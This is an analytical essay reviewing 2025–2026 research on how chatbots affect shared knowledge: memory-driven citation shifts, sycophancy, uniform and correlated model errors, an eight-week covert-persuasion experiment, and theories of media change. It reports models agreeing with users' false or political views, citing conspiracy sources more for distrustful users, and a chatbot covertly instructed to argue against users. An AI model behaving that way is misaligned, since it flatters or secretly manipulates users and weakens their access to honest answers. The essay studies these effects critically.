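Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. They also put the questions directly to the underlying models, without any user's history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% without user history, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. Some of this gap may come from instructions that OpenAI and Google add to their public chatbots rather than from information stored about each user. The two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also long out of date.

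A more recent experiment varied only what the system remembered about the user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question every time. Some runs included one remembered sentence about the user. With a memory that the user liked a certain publisher, the models put that publisher among their first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. With a memory that the user was a Republican, their citations shifted to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The shift for Democrats was smaller and not statistically significant.

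One of the ten search results for each question contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 5.5 cited that result in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, when its memory included that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. None of the other five models showed a statistically significant change, and the three from OpenAI never cited the result. A model can cite an article in order to reject it, so these figures don't show that Claude endorsed the claims. Hagar used a research setup, and the companies' own apps may behave differently. If they behave similarly, two voters could ask the same question, check every link and still have read different news sources.

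It is less clear whether memory makes models repeat a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems went along with users' misconceptions more than models that received the earlier conversation itself. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) also describes factual errors that match a user's history. But on one set of factual questions in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), eight of nine models agreed with users' wrong beliefs about as often with personalisation as without it. The results may differ because the simulated users in *Recalling Too Well* had stated their misconceptions in earlier conversations, so the memory system could save them.

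### Agreeing with the user

People often state their opinions while asking a chatbot a question, so it can pick them up without a long memory. Models tend to go along with what the user believes, even when it is false, which researchers call sycophancy. This tendency comes partly from training, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more considerations for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, though newer models were no worse than older ones.

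How much answers differ between users depends on the subject. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The scripted users revealed a randomly assigned opinion in small talk and then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers about abortion, and that position moved towards the user's. It differed by about three points between strongly conservative and strongly liberal users, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and hardly ever with anyone else.

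On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user, while xAI's Grok 4.3 shifted the most towards climate sceptics' views. This is fairly reassuring, because the causes of climate change, unlike whether abortion should be legal, are a matter of published evidence. The experiment did not include harder questions, such as whether a particular policy reduced crime, where evidence exists but experts dispute it.

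*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more certain and more extreme in their views. They also rated agreeable chatbots as less biased, so they were unlikely to notice the problem.

People also choose systems that share their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to check headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Newspaper readers have long done the same, but anyone can buy the other side's paper and see exactly what its readers saw.

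### Answers that are too alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides the best-known evidence for uniformity. It reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers fell into just two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons, and the sculptor and the pickpocket were both more common than the weaver. They also criticise the original study for measuring similarity by comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Two answers to the same prompt passed the study's similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time even when they expressed different ideas. The models'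 answers in the original study passed it two or three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

The original study also didn't measure how similar people's answers are. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares the similarity of models' answers with that of people's answers in several languages. On a scale where 1 means the same, answers from two models scored 0.75 on average, and answers from two people about 0.66.

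It is harder to show that people who use AI have begun to write alike. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) explains that a common similarity score rises as texts get longer, regardless of their content. On the computer help site Super User, the score jumped after ChatGPT came out, but the average answer had also grown from 103 to 109 words, and the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), one researcher withdrew a finding that ChatGPT had narrowed conservative speech on Reddit, citing the same problem.

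Metaphors are also a poor guide to factual answers, where agreement is often good. If 25 models all give 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, more variety would not improve the answer. Uniformity does harm when a question has many good answers or when the shared answer is wrong.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measures how many different claims models make about a subject, using the effective number of claims, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each claim's share of the total. If a model makes four claims equally often, the effective number is 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and the other three make up 5% each, it is about 1.8.

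Tests of 27 models on 155 subjects found that the variety of claims in their answers had increased substantially since 2022, but every system still gave less variety than the top 40 Google results. Letting a model retrieve web pages increased variety, while larger models were less varied than smaller ones. The measure doesn't show whether the extra claims are true, so a page of nonsense in the search results would also raise the score. This limitation matters less for questions with many valid answers. On these, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often return to the same few standard answers.

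Shared mistakes are the more serious problem because they make a second opinion less useful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are as accurate together as about 2.1 independent forecasters. For the three models, the figure is about 1.2, so someone who consults all three learns little more than someone who consults one. These models are old, but better ones may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language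 Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more of their errors in common.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company whose chatbot answers questions for a billion people could secretly instruct it to promote an opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work. The researchers built their own chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. The experiment was about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

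For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
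| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical text on the subject per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The margin of error for the covert 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support for the payment could be zero. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to make its case. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Users who saw the arguments changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. Users of the covert version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

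The two effects differ partly because of timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas most covert arguments were days or weeks old. In a separate test on social media, the effect of a directed conversation fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations over three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the covert one.

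The experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction is a weak way to change opinions on a subject that people seldom discuss with a chatbot. It doesn't measure the influence of chatbots as a medium, because everyone in it used one. If chatbots make people less likely to open sources, this would have happened in both groups, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Similarly, someone in 1500 could have printed two versions of a pamphlet and measured which persuaded more readers, but the comparison wouldn't have shown the effects of stable texts.

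The result also may not apply to facts. A person who asks a chatbot when a law took effect has already raised the subject, and often has no earlier belief for a wrong answer to overcome.

### Theories of what a new medium changes

Historians, literary scholars and economists have made larger claims about media and truth. An eight-week experiment can't settle these claims, but each depends on a mechanism that later evidence could support or undermine.

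According to one theory, people are returning to the habits of oral culture. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), Walter Ong argued that people without writing keep only the knowledge they go on repeating, and adjust it to suit the present. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a tradition of the Gonja people, in what is now Ghana, that the founder of their state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared and the founder in the story had five sons, a change that could be detected only because the earlier version had been written down.

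Thomas Pettitt, a scholar of folklore and early literature, calls the age of print the "Gutenberg parenthesis", an interruption of about five centuries between two periods in which texts change as people pass them on. The journalist Jeff Jarvis used the phrase as the title of a 2023 book about what people leaving the age of print can learn from those who entered it.

A chatbot fits this theory because it composes each answer afresh, as a storyteller does. But it draws on a vast number of written documents, and many of its conversations remain in users' accounts. The theory also assumes that print was about as stable as Eisenstein thought, which Johns disputes. The theory would look doubtful if heavy chatbot users still settled disputes by finding a dated document as often as other people do.

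In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare AI with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail, and they think a language model summarises written culture in a similar way. Because a model is most accurate about what its training texts mention often, it could make culture more uniform, although people could also design systems that bring out different perspectives. They expect much to depend on the institutions people build around AI, like the editors, peer review and libel law that developed around print.

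They also wrote that AI systems were still very far from the human ability to work out new truths about the world. An important discovery by a model would be evidence against that claim, and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like one, although a mathematician guided the work. The theory's claim about institutions has held up better. Mathematicians could accept the proof quickly because they had already built the means to check it. This claim would be wrong if AI answers became reliable and easy to check through better models alone, without any such institutions.

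The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum warned in a 2023 essay of a "textpocalypse", a flood of machine-written text. A long, fluent page used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on the subject. That evidence disappears when text takes almost no effort to produce. New models also learn from the output of old ones. AI-written text has spread quickly, but so far much less on well-connected websites. If readers can still find reliable pages as the amount of AI text grows, his warning will prove too pessimistic.

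Economists have described a different danger, that people will stop producing the knowledge AI systems learn from. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model (*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, 2026), a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and the same effort produces some of each. Suppose someone spends an evening working out why their boiler keeps stopping, then posts the solution on a forum. If a chatbot diagnoses the fault instead, the owner saves an evening but the forum gets no post. If enough people rely on chatbots this way, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks and the chatbots' advice eventually gets worse.

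In the model, general knowledge collapses completely only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people sharply cut their own efforts in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries for often leaving out these conditions. The model also oddly implies that slightly worse advice could make people better off in the long run, because they would keep learning. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model.

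Activity has fallen on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and on Wikipedia articles similar to what ChatGPT offers. This is consistent with the theory, but a forum could lose thousands of repeated questions without losing much new knowledge. A steady supply of new solutions as AI use grows would be stronger evidence against the theory. AI systems can also add to the shared stock of knowledge, as they now do in mathematics. In the model's extension for machine-generated knowledge, some general knowledge always survives. This helps less with a problem like a faulty boiler, which somebody still has to inspect.

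*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people's learning worse in at least one respect.

### From "this can be looked up" to "the system says so"

Critics of AI answers worry that people will start defending claims by saying "the AI says so" instead of "you can look it up". Someone who cites the AI this way is asking others to accept an authority rather than check the claim.

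The contrast between shared texts and individual answers is less sharp than it sounds, because few readers ever looked things up and citing an encyclopedia is also an appeal to authority. The two friends accepted 1889 without visiting an archive. But other people can at least open an encyclopedia and read the same text, whereas someone who says "the AI says so" leaves out which system gave the answer, when and to whom. On a political question, they may also leave out what the user told the chatbot first.

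People who ask Grok to check a post on X already appeal to AI in public, where everyone can argue about the same reply. It is hard to tell whether a wider shift is under way. Surveys of trust don't resolve this, because someone who trusts a chatbot may use it either to find documents or to avoid reading them. Researchers would learn more by watching what people do when two AI answers conflict, such as opening a source or asking a third chatbot.

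One reply to the critics is that people have always taken most of what they know on trust. Nobody remembers being born, so people know their date of birth from their parents and a certificate. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig made a similar point about science, using a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work alone, so each had to trust the others.

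This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is irrational to believe an answer without checking it. It is also a reason to compare AI with what people would otherwise rely on, such as a confident friend or a half-remembered article. If an AI system is right more often than those sources, refusing to rely on it would leave people with more false beliefs. People trust pocket calculators without redoing the sums, and a well-tested AI system could deserve similar trust.

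A calculator gives everyone the same result, so one person's test is useful to everybody. A language model's answers can depend on the user's history, but researchers usually test models without any. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests don't reliably predict what a model will do in someone's own account. It could do well on neutral questions and still agree with a user's false belief. To find out, testers have to try it with users who have different opinions and memories, as Timoneda and Hagar did.

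People who rely on testimony can often check it with someone else, who is likely to make different mistakes. This protection is much weaker if both sources are language models that make many of the same errors. Even a well-tested system is therefore safer to rely on while people can still consult an engineer's report or a local newspaper.

Public test results for chatbots could preserve some of people's ability to check things for themselves. A resident who can't judge whether the bridge is safe could at least look up how often a chatbot has been wrong about similar questions. The results would have to cover the version the resident is using. When Timoneda compared two releases of Grok, the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position had hardly changed, so a test that reported only the average would not have shown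 the difference.
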